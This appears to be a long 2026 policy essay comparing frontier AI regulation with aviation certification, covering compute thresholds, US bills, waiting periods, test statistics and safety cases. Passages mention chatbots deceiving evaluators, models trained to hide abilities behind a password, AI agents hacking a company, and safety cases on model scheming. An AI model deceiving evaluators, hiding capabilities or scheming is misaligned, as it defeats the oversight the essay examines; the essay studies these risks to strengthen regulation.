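|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% (8–16%) | None | 13% |
| 50% | 22% (16–28%) | None | 37% |
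| 75% | 31% (24–38%) | 50% (44–56%) | 52% |
| 100% | 38% (30–46%) | 60% (53–67%) | 61% |

The agency opens an issue paper recording that Heron scored nine points above the top of its range. Larkfield has to revise its later estimates and now expects the finished model to solve 60 percent of the tasks, which is more than the data center's security rating allows.

Salvador would let the board stop training if the board would probably have refused authorization had it seen the new forecast at the start. He would also allow a pause in extreme cases, for example when a model matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and is still expected to improve substantially. The board pauses Heron's training, and the agency states in the issue paper that training may not resume until Larkfield protects the weights against stronger attackers.

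Larkfield replies that new programming data probably caused the jump. It offers to give fewer employees access to the weights, strengthen the data center's defenses and test Heron twice as often. Under Salvador's plan, Larkfield doesn't have to prove why Heron improved, because developers often can't explain surprising improvements. It can restore confidence by making accurate predictions from then on, or by arguing that the new abilities aren't a serious concern.

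Three weeks later, inspectors confirm that the new security works. The board conditionally approves resuming training, keeping the objection open until the next checkpoint. At 75 percent of the planned compute, Heron scores 52 percent, within the revised range. The board writes its conclusion and closes the objection.

Closing an objection this way lets both sides know beforehand what result will settle it. One accurate forecast is weak evidence, though. It suggests that Larkfield again understands how fast Heron is improving at these tasks, but it doesn't make the ability less dangerous. The better security reduces the risk of theft, and a later gate covers what Heron will do for its users.

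While Heron trains, the agency and Larkfield also prepare for the tests that will follow. Aircraft makers plan their tests in a separate phase beforehand, but Salvador saves time by running the planning alongside several months of training. The agency leads on Heron's certification basis, while Larkfield leads on a certification plan, which sets out the tests, procedures and schedule for proving each requirement.

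Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the whole list to be complete enough that a model meeting it is safe to deploy. He concedes that early lists may have to rely on broad principles. The requirements would depend on the planned use. A model for a developer's own trusted staff, for instance, might need less testing for bias than a public chatbot.

Heron's unusual abilities lead to two special conditions. The first, which Salvador gives as an example, applies because Heron can use the internet by itself. Many websites publish a file listing the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, and Heron must reliably obey it. The second applies because Heron's score jumped. When skilled testers try to get around its safeguards, Heron may give useful help with a break-in no more than once in every 1,000 attempts.

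The gate opens when the agency has verified the certification basis, the certification plan and the final version of the model. The plan has to cover every requirement, so that passing all the tests shows that Heron complies with them all. If the plan leaves a requirement unproven, Larkfield has to add a test before continuing.

### Showing and finding compliance

In aviation, the applicant shows that its product complies, and the regulator decides whether it does. Larkfield runs the tests in its plan, using techniques that bring out Heron's most dangerous behavior, including any techniques that future customers could use. Where no single test can prove that a requirement is met, Larkfield writes a safety case that divides the requirement into smaller claims. It submits results as they come in so the agency can start checking them early.

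The agency has full access to Heron, including its weights. It repeats a sample of Larkfield's tests, much as the FAA sends its own pilots to fly a new aircraft. Salvador suggests keeping the choice of tests secret from the developer and building a private collection of further tests.

If the board cannot confirm that Heron meets a requirement, it can ask for more tests or a better argument, or decide that Heron fails in its present form. Larkfield may then change the model or the planned deployment. If it changes the model, it must repeat a large sample of the completed tests, so it will often prefer to restrict the deployment.

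Larkfield plans to let business customers retrain Heron. The agency's testers use this service to weaken Heron's safeguards, and the retrained copy helps with a break-in in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The agency opens a second issue paper. Larkfield drops the retraining service, and without it the testers fail in all 5,000 attempts. The board closes the objection.

Heron itself has not changed. Anyone who stole its weights could still retrain it, so this closure depends on Larkfield's security and its willingness to keep the service switched off.

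The board considers the evidence as a whole before it makes a final decision. It then issues two documents. The model deployment card states the conditions under which Larkfield may deploy Heron, and any other deployment is illegal. The card permits a chatbot and a programming interface, bars customers from retraining the model, and includes an emergency shutdown procedure. The second document, the instructions for continued safety, sets out Larkfield's duties after release.

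### After deployment

This is the last gate, and Heron's certificate needs no regular renewal. Larkfield and the agency periodically test Heron again with the newest techniques, because better software around a model can make it more capable without changing its weights. Larkfield also reports harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors check that it is following the deployment card. If it isn't, the agency can fine Larkfield or suspend or revoke the certificate.

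Larkfield must tell the agency before it retrains Heron to fix a safety problem. Heron would normally stay in service during the change. If the change is significant, the agency has a sample of the tests repeated in the meantime. Keeping Heron in service lets fixes reach users quickly, including fixes that contain mistakes.

### The challenges Salvador calls deep

Salvador lists 13 challenges to his plan and grades 12 of them by how serious they are. He calls three shallow, meaning that they pose no significant barrier. Another four are "blurry," because the evidence doesn't yet show how serious they are. The remaining five are deep, and certification cannot succeed without significant further work on them:

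- Stopping developers from deploying a model without permission, for example inside the company or by secretly substituting it for an approved one.
- Writing a certification basis that covers every important way a model could cause harm.
- Finding tests that reliably show whether a model meets each requirement.
- Keeping the compute threshold useful as better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers build capable models with less compute and money.
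- Keeping delays and costs low enough to preserve the American lead in AI.

He considers the second of these perhaps the most threatening. Aviation rules often come from imagining a particular failure. For example, airliners must have an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated. The harms of frontier models are less familiar, and regulators may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. They may also control each danger separately and miss what happens when several combine.

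The checkpoints have the same problem. The agency caught Heron's surprising ability only because Larkfield had included a test for it. If Heron had improved just as fast at something nobody tested, every score could have stayed within its range.

Even a good test can give misleading results. In some experiments, chatbots have deceived the people evaluating them. A developer could also train a model to hide its full abilities unless a user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An employee eventually told regulators, and Salvador wants stronger protection and rewards for whistleblowers at AI companies.

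Internal use is harder still to police. Larkfield could copy Heron on the day training ends and give the copy to its engineers, months before the board decides anything. The agency would know Heron exists, because it supervised the training, but it might be unable to see who was using it.

Salvador draws some hope about delays from drug regulation, where the median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. He expects an AI regulator to become faster too, as it builds up standard tests and guidance. He concludes that none of the five challenges seems insurmountable. That is optimistic, since two of them concern what a safe model must do and how anyone could prove that a model does it. The security requirements before training depend much less on solving those two problems, and a government could adopt them sooner than any other part of the plan.

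### The plan at the pace of 2026

Salvador assumed each developer would release a new generation of models about every one to two years, and that the agency would receive at most a few new projects a year. By 2026, leading developers were releasing several models within months.

The difference would greatly change the agency's workload. If five developers each submit a model every 18 months and each project takes nine months, the agency has two or three projects open at a time. If each developer submits four models a year, the agency has 15. Salvador counted on a small caseload to keep reviews quick and to let the agency manage with few technical experts.

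Many of these releases are probably improved or cheaper versions of an existing model, which the plan barely covers. Small changes to an existing model might not need a board, and Larkfield could retrain Heron for safety after giving notice. But suppose Larkfield trains Heron for months more to make it a much better programmer. Read literally, the compute threshold includes Heron's original pretraining, so the new model would have to go through the whole process again. If the agency instead treated the new model as a small change, a large gain in ability might escape full review.

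In aviation, an amended type certificate lets a manufacturer build on the approval of an earlier design. Getting one typically takes three to five years, according to the FAA. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, which had major changes from the previous 737, and received approval in March 2017, about five years after applying. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system absent from the previous 737 repeatedly pushed their noses down. A regulator that reviews only the changes to a design therefore has to understand how they affect the rest of the design.

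The research organization Mitre studied how to improve the amended certificate and found no clear safety benefit in allowing one only for a set period after the original approval, according to Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. It saw more promise in requiring derivative designs to meet newer rules in the areas most critical to safety. For Heron's successor, this would mean repeating the break-in tests under the latest requirements while accepting some older evidence on matters that further training was unlikely to affect.

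Special conditions would also need a faster procedure. The A380's uncontroversial gust condition took more than five months, which could be as long as an entire training run. A condition that the agency proposed halfway through Heron's training might not be final until long after Larkfield wanted to release the model.

Most of the A380's requirements came from existing regulations, so it doesn't show how special conditions work when almost everything about a product is new. The first certified AI models would have hardly any existing regulations to draw on. Electric air taxis that take off vertically are a closer comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* explains that their developers must meet special conditions. At a House hearing in December 2025, the subcommittee's chair said that no company yet had a type certificate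 for one, and executives were concerned that the FAA had not identified the standards for novel designs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). An AI regulator that opened before it had written its basic requirements could leave developers waiting in the same way.

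## What triggers a gate and which activities it controls

Most of the main American proposals of 2026 use training compute as a trigger, as Salvador's plan does with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they set different thresholds and combine them with other tests. They differ even more on what a developer above the threshold would need permission to do.

### Choosing which models to cover

Training compute is the most popular trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Governments often learn what a model can do only after a developer has trained or even released it, though regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, as Belfield concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A high compute threshold also exempts nearly every company. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and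 Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. A small model that specializes in designing viruses could fall far below the compute threshold and still help a bioterrorist more than a much larger chatbot would.

A capability test targets the danger directly. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, would define covered models by both training volume and capability, but gives no figure for either. But someone has to test a model to learn whether it needs testing, and the developer has a reason to prefer tests on which its model scores poorly.

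The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, bases its most severe rule on a capability test. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, this definition might already cover models on sale today.

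Other proposals use financial thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds protect universities and start-ups, which could least afford to comply.

A test based on revenue alone would miss a well-funded lab that sells nothing. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act had this gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* (Canary Institute, 2026) called it the "Ilya loophole," after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion.

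The bill now closes most of the gap by sorting developers into three tiers:

- **Every developer above the compute line** would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue.
- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
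- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment.

The bill's upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory without revenue would escape the heavier duties however much it spent. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it would cover that laboratory.

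A rule could also apply to any model that clearly improves on earlier ones. It would catch an algorithmic breakthrough that a compute threshold misses, but it could let through a series of small improvements. If only gains of 10 percent or more counted, a developer could make ten successive gains of 9 percent and end up with a score 2.4 times as high. And if the rule compared each model with the best in the industry, a company that was still catching up would never trigger it, even if its security was much worse than its rivals'.

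### How a fixed line ages

The table shows how much training compute it would take, at two assumed rates of algorithmic progress, to match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the law passed.

| Years after the law passes | Efficiency doubles every year | Efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
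| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, according to Belfield. At the faster rate, a developer using that much compute could match the original 10²⁶ model within two years and remain far below the threshold. Starting at 10²⁵ instead, as Anthropic proposes, would only delay this, because efficiency gains would offset the tenfold difference in 3.3 years at the slower rate and 2.1 years at the faster one.

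Post-training compute can also determine whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act adds the two together, so it covers the model, whereas a law that counted only pretraining would not.

Neither approach counts the compute that a model uses after training. A model with 200 billion weights performs roughly 400 billion operations for each word fragment it writes. If its developer lets it write a million fragments of reasoning about a problem instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute on that answer, while its training compute stays the same. The model may then solve a hard problem that it would otherwise have failed.

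A fixed compute threshold can also become too low. Belfield thought it might be possible by 2030 to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is 2,000 times the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. By then, the Act's threshold could cover many models far from the frontier.

Whether the line should rise or fall therefore depends on what the law is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the line should fall as developers need fewer resources to build a model with that ability. If the concern is the unknown abilities of the most advanced models, the line should rise with the frontier. Belfield wants it to rise so that it affects only a few systems. The FRONTIER Act requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing the line every two years, but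 allows the official only to raise it. The Canary Institute wants the official to be able to lower it too.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the head of a new AI department would adjust a threshold of 10²⁵ every year. A 2025 Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Requiring approval protects developers from a sudden change, but it slows updates to a number that could be out of date within two years.

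The United States keeps no public count of models above 10²⁶. Salvador knew of none in 2024. Several leading models have probably exceeded that threshold since, but the total depends partly on what counts as a separate model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If all four came from one pretraining run above the threshold, the FRONTIER Act would treat them as four covered models. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies would fall into the bill's top tier. If each released four such models a year, the count would grow by 20 annually.

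### Permission to train

The best argument for a gate before training is still the risk of theft. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had reached the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield would first require companies to tell the government about large planned training runs, and later to submit a safety case covering the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

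Because large runs need enormous data centers and scarce chips, Belfield expects a regulator to deal with only 5 to 10 companies.

The case against this plan is that expensive computers would stand idle while reviewers judged a forecast. Belfield considers the added burden small because companies already plan large runs carefully and can carry out only one or two a year. Developers now release models much more often than that. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

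The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until the new AI department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, companies would need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause has no fixed end, so Congress would prolong it by failing to fund the department. The ban on modifications could also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety fault.

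### Permission to use a model inside the company

Between training and release, only the developer can use its most capable model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The Canary Institute cited that week's events as a reason for the law to cover internal use.

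Internal use is hard to gate because testing a model is a kind of use. A developer has to run a model under realistic conditions to learn what it can do, and its security staff may want the newest model to search for weaknesses in the company's own systems. A gate would have to allow some people to do some tasks from the first day, and inspectors would find it hard to tell these tasks from forbidden ones. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the developer, but requires a safety framework that explains how the developer decides whether to use a model internally.

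A narrower gate would apply only when a model helps build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. Better evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to study each one, and a hidden flaw might pass from one model to another.

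It is hard to say exactly what such a gate would forbid. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would cover an engineer using a coding agent to improve a training program, or an agent running experiments and picking the best results. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation but thinks it sensible, in principle, to evaluate a model before it helps develop its successor. Lorica finds a stricter idea, requiring three to nine months of public use first, less convincing because ordinary customers' use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools.

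### Permission to release a model

At release, reviewers can examine a finished model and its safeguards. Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a model should stay off the market if it fails its review. A release review is also the last chance to stop a model with open weights.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in June 2026 in the essay that accompanied the company's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that qualified outsiders test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers.

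A gate at release comes too late to prevent theft, and it could encourage internal use, since a company that can't sell its best model can still use it for research. It also gives the government power over products that many people rely on. Sexton acknowledges that agencies can take years to decide while new models appear within months, and that a president could block a model for political reasons. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard.

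The FRONTIER Act has no gate at any of these points. The government could intervene only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or deployment. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

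Such an order works much like a clinical hold, with a stated objection and a way to close it. But the developer may proceed until the government intervenes. Sexton's main criticism is that a model can reach the public without anyone deciding whether to block it.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Activity controlled | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, written in 2024 and posted in July 2025 | Training compute, about 10²⁶ and rising | Training, then release | In later phases, a regulator approves each run and each release |
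| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Release | The government may block or deter a release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10²⁶; heavier duties for richer companies | Development, internal use and release, but only in an emergency | Temporary orders; no advance approval |
| Third Way (Sexton), August 2026 | Training volume and capability | Release | A model that fails its review stays off the market |
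| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | At least 10²⁵, adjusted yearly; a capability test for the ban | Training, modification and release | A pause, then permits; a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A new model much stronger than earlier ones | Mainly use of the model to build its successor | An automatic wait that an agency may extend; power to block risky training |

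OpenAI also published a federal framework in June, which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) summarizes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has a federal framework of its own.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

In November, five months after comparing models to airplanes, Amodei asked for controls much earlier in a model's life. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

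The speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Amodei doesn't think today's AI can build its successor without human help, but he expects it may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running out of control.

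A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, however quickly AI learned to do research. A 60-day wait would allow about six.

The rule would also slow a company down most when a new model was a large improvement. Suppose a company's current model lets its researchers work 1.8 times as fast as they could alone, and a new one would raise that to 2 times. During a 75-day wait, they do as much with the old model as they could have done in 67.5 days with the new one, so they lose about a week. If the new model would raise it to 5 times, they could have done the same work in 27 days, so they lose 48 days. The rule would barely affect gradual progress but would restrain a sudden jump, which is when people most need time to understand a new model.

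A fixed wait differs from a gate because it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has examined the model. It lasts as long for a safe model as for a dangerous one. A careful developer could use the time for tests, but one that did nothing could proceed on the same day. Nobody has to identify a problem, and the developer does not have to answer any objections.

That simplicity also has advantages. Nobody has to decide in advance what makes a model safe enough to do AI research, a question Salvador's plan leaves largely unanswered. The company knows when it can continue, and officials have less opportunity to favor one company over another. Congress could therefore adopt a wait before anyone writes the standards for a full gate.

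The agency's power to extend the waiting period could turn it into a gate, like the FDA's 30-day review of a new drug trial. For an extension to work as a gate rather than just a longer wait, the agency would need access to the model from the first day, a list of permitted grounds for an extension, and a duty to tell the developer how to end the extension. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders already include that last requirement.

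The law would also have to define when the waiting period starts, or a developer could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research for months before declaring the model complete. It would have to cover customers too, or a rival could buy access to a new model and use it for research that the model's developer was not yet allowed to do.

### Too weak, unworkable or self-serving

Some critics think these plans ask too little of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports Amodei's call for risk reports but suspects that a determined company could game any requirement. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another as its real policy. He also points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests by law adds little unless a bad result has consequences. The same criticism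 applies to a waiting period that expires regardless of what the tests find.

Sanders wants to stop development rather than slow it. Several employees of AI companies support his bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity." The same AP story, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), gives the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, when the new Congress convenes with a Democratic majority.

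Others doubt that the plans could work. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence. When Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described it as an extremely complex form of arms control, because leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree. A waiting period under American law would not require that agreement, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a substantial part of that lead if it delayed American progress by the same amount of time.

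Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in the rules. The June call came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, Scientific American noted. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus described the call as "cost-free" rhetoric about an option the company did not plan to take. That charge is harder to make against the November proposal, since by then Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

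Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

The strength of the first objection depends on the bill. Under the FRONTIER Act, a newcomer that crossed the compute threshold would at first only have to report on its models and incidents. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it would need a permit before training a covered model, while established rivals could keep selling models they had released before the pause.

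## Writing the requirements and deciding when an objection is closed

Once a law has established which models need permission, someone has to write the requirements a model must meet to get it. If a requirement is vague, the reviewer and the developer can always disagree about whether it has been met. That disagreement comes late in the process, when the developer has already spent its money and the reviewer has to decide.

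### From a worry to a test

A regulator worried that a model will help criminals break into computers could require that it not give attackers meaningful help. Nobody could test whether a model met that requirement, though hardly anyone would disagree with it. For Larkfield's invented model Heron, the agency set a more exact limit, allowing useful help with a break-in no more than once in every 1,000 attempts by skilled testers to get around the safeguards.

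Even that leaves a lot undefined. The agency has to say who counts as skilled, how long a tester may spend on one attempt, and which tools Heron can use. It has to define useful help, perhaps as a step that works against a realistic copy of the target and that the tester could not have found with an ordinary search. It also has to say how confident it needs to be in the result, since no number of attempts can measure a failure rate exactly. Once the results are in, the two sides will argue about whatever the agency left undefined.

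In *Certified Safe*, the plan behind the Heron example, Salvador asks for tests that reliably pass models that meet a requirement and fail those that don't. He also wants the requirements to be numerical wherever possible. For example, a public chatbot might have to stay below a set rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a standard collection of questions for measuring social bias. Some regulators already set very precise limits. For commercial space launches, the FAA caps expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast at 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches at that level of risk. Salvador thinks it is unreasonable to expect similar precision for frontier AI while its harms are so unfamiliar.

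Specific rules also have weaknesses. Salvador warns that a list of narrow tests can miss an important part of safety while giving false assurance. Tests also become less useful over time, since models reach the top scores on nearly all of them within a few years. A developer that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it. A broad principle avoids these problems, but a company cannot tell from a principle when it has done enough.

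Aviation combines the two. The regulation sets the requirement, and the FAA explains how to show compliance in separate guidance called advisory circulars. An AI regulator could put "no meaningful help to attackers" in its regulations and the 1-in-1,000 test in guidance, which it could replace every year. Salvador suggests starting closer to principles and moving toward rules as regulators learn. That order makes sense while nobody knows which tests predict real harm, but the first applicants will know the least about what reviewers will accept.

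### How many attempts a number requires

Suppose Heron gives useful help in a share *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail to get help is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of *p* or higher with 95 percent confidence, the agency needs that chance to be 5 percent or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

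For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. If the agency allows one success, the testers need more attempts.

| Rate to exclude | Attempts with no successes | Attempts with at most one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Larkfield and the agency have to choose a column before testing starts. Suppose they plan on 3,000 attempts, see one success, and then extend the test to 4,750. Allowing this second chance means a model exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. The difference is small, but it grows if the developer can keep extending the test until the model passes.

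The limit also needs thought because real attackers can try again. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The requirement protects people only if Larkfield also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

### Safety cases and the doubts about them

Many requirements can't be judged by counting failures alone, and for these the developer needs a safety case. To write one, the developer divides an overall claim into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence, and explains at every step why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

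*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template whose overall claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two supporting claims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The paper examines a fragment with just seven components, many fewer than a full safety case has. Reaching 95 percent confidence overall would require 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

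This arithmetic applies when the argument needs every component and the components are independent. A developer can do better by supporting one claim with several independent arguments. Two that are each 80 percent convincing leave only a 4 percent chance that both are wrong. Estimates like these rest heavily on judgment, and Barrett, Fox and their colleagues found the process of making them more useful than the numbers. They also point out that frontier AI has no standard for how much assurance is enough, unlike cars and aircraft software.

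A safety case can be complete and still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, although it had a safety case. Investigators found that everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as paperwork. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, use the crash to argue for starting from doubt. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false, and their confidence grows as they remove those reasons. They call each reason a defeater, and it can attack the case in three places:

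- **The claim:** the valve will open, unless it is stuck.
- **The evidence:** all the tests passed, but the engineers tested a different version from the one in service.
- **The reasoning:** the engineers resolved every doubt on their list, but the list may have left one out.

Removing a doubt is often a matter of degree. If the doubt is that sorting software has a defect, Diemert and colleagues would accept code inspection and testing as grounds for moderate confidence, but would require a mathematical proof as well for high confidence. Nobody has such a proof for the behavior of a frontier model, so on this scale the evidence for most claims about one would support moderate confidence at most.

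In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built defeaters into a broader method. They compare defeaters to hazards and say engineers should search an argument for ways it could be wrong, just as they search a machine for ways it could hurt someone. They also ask reviewers to consider how likely each piece of evidence would be if the opposite claim were true. A test result that is almost as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one is weak evidence, however good it looks.

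*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a reviewer's doubt is resolved. The doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here", as long as the reviewer attaches it to a point in the argument. Everything that depends on that point then counts as unsupported, up to the overall claim, so the case cannot close. Someone then investigates the doubt and refines it into a specific counterclaim. If the counterclaim is true, the developer must change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk, which is allowed only when the flaw is insignificant. If it is false, the developer records why and keeps the record on file for anyone who later raises the same doubt.

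This is very close to a formal objection and its closure. The main difference is that a developer writing a safety case for its own use can accept the residual risks itself, while at an approval gate the reviewer decides whether to accept them.

### Doubts left open in recent cases

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually clear safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

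*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step review of DeepMind's argument by six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months. It reports that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities being tested in real use.

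The reviewers also challenged the theory behind the case. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model would need comparable skill. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything, and it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. That counterexample is enough to require a better argument. A 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, is a poor example because the firm's loss of over $460 million falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm.

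DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters but still expected its case to hold for the near future. It did not say how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. The reviewers may have been too strict. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research, and they judged it by a method one of them had helped invent. Still, an agency deciding whether to approve Gemini would have needed answers to the same questions.

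Other cases have similar gaps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed from safety engineering. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries out a case for a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The case relies partly on taking the agent out of service if it begins to scheme. The paper raises three challenges about timing: staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent's abilities might grow while the case is still in force, and its code might already be running in robots the company has shipped.

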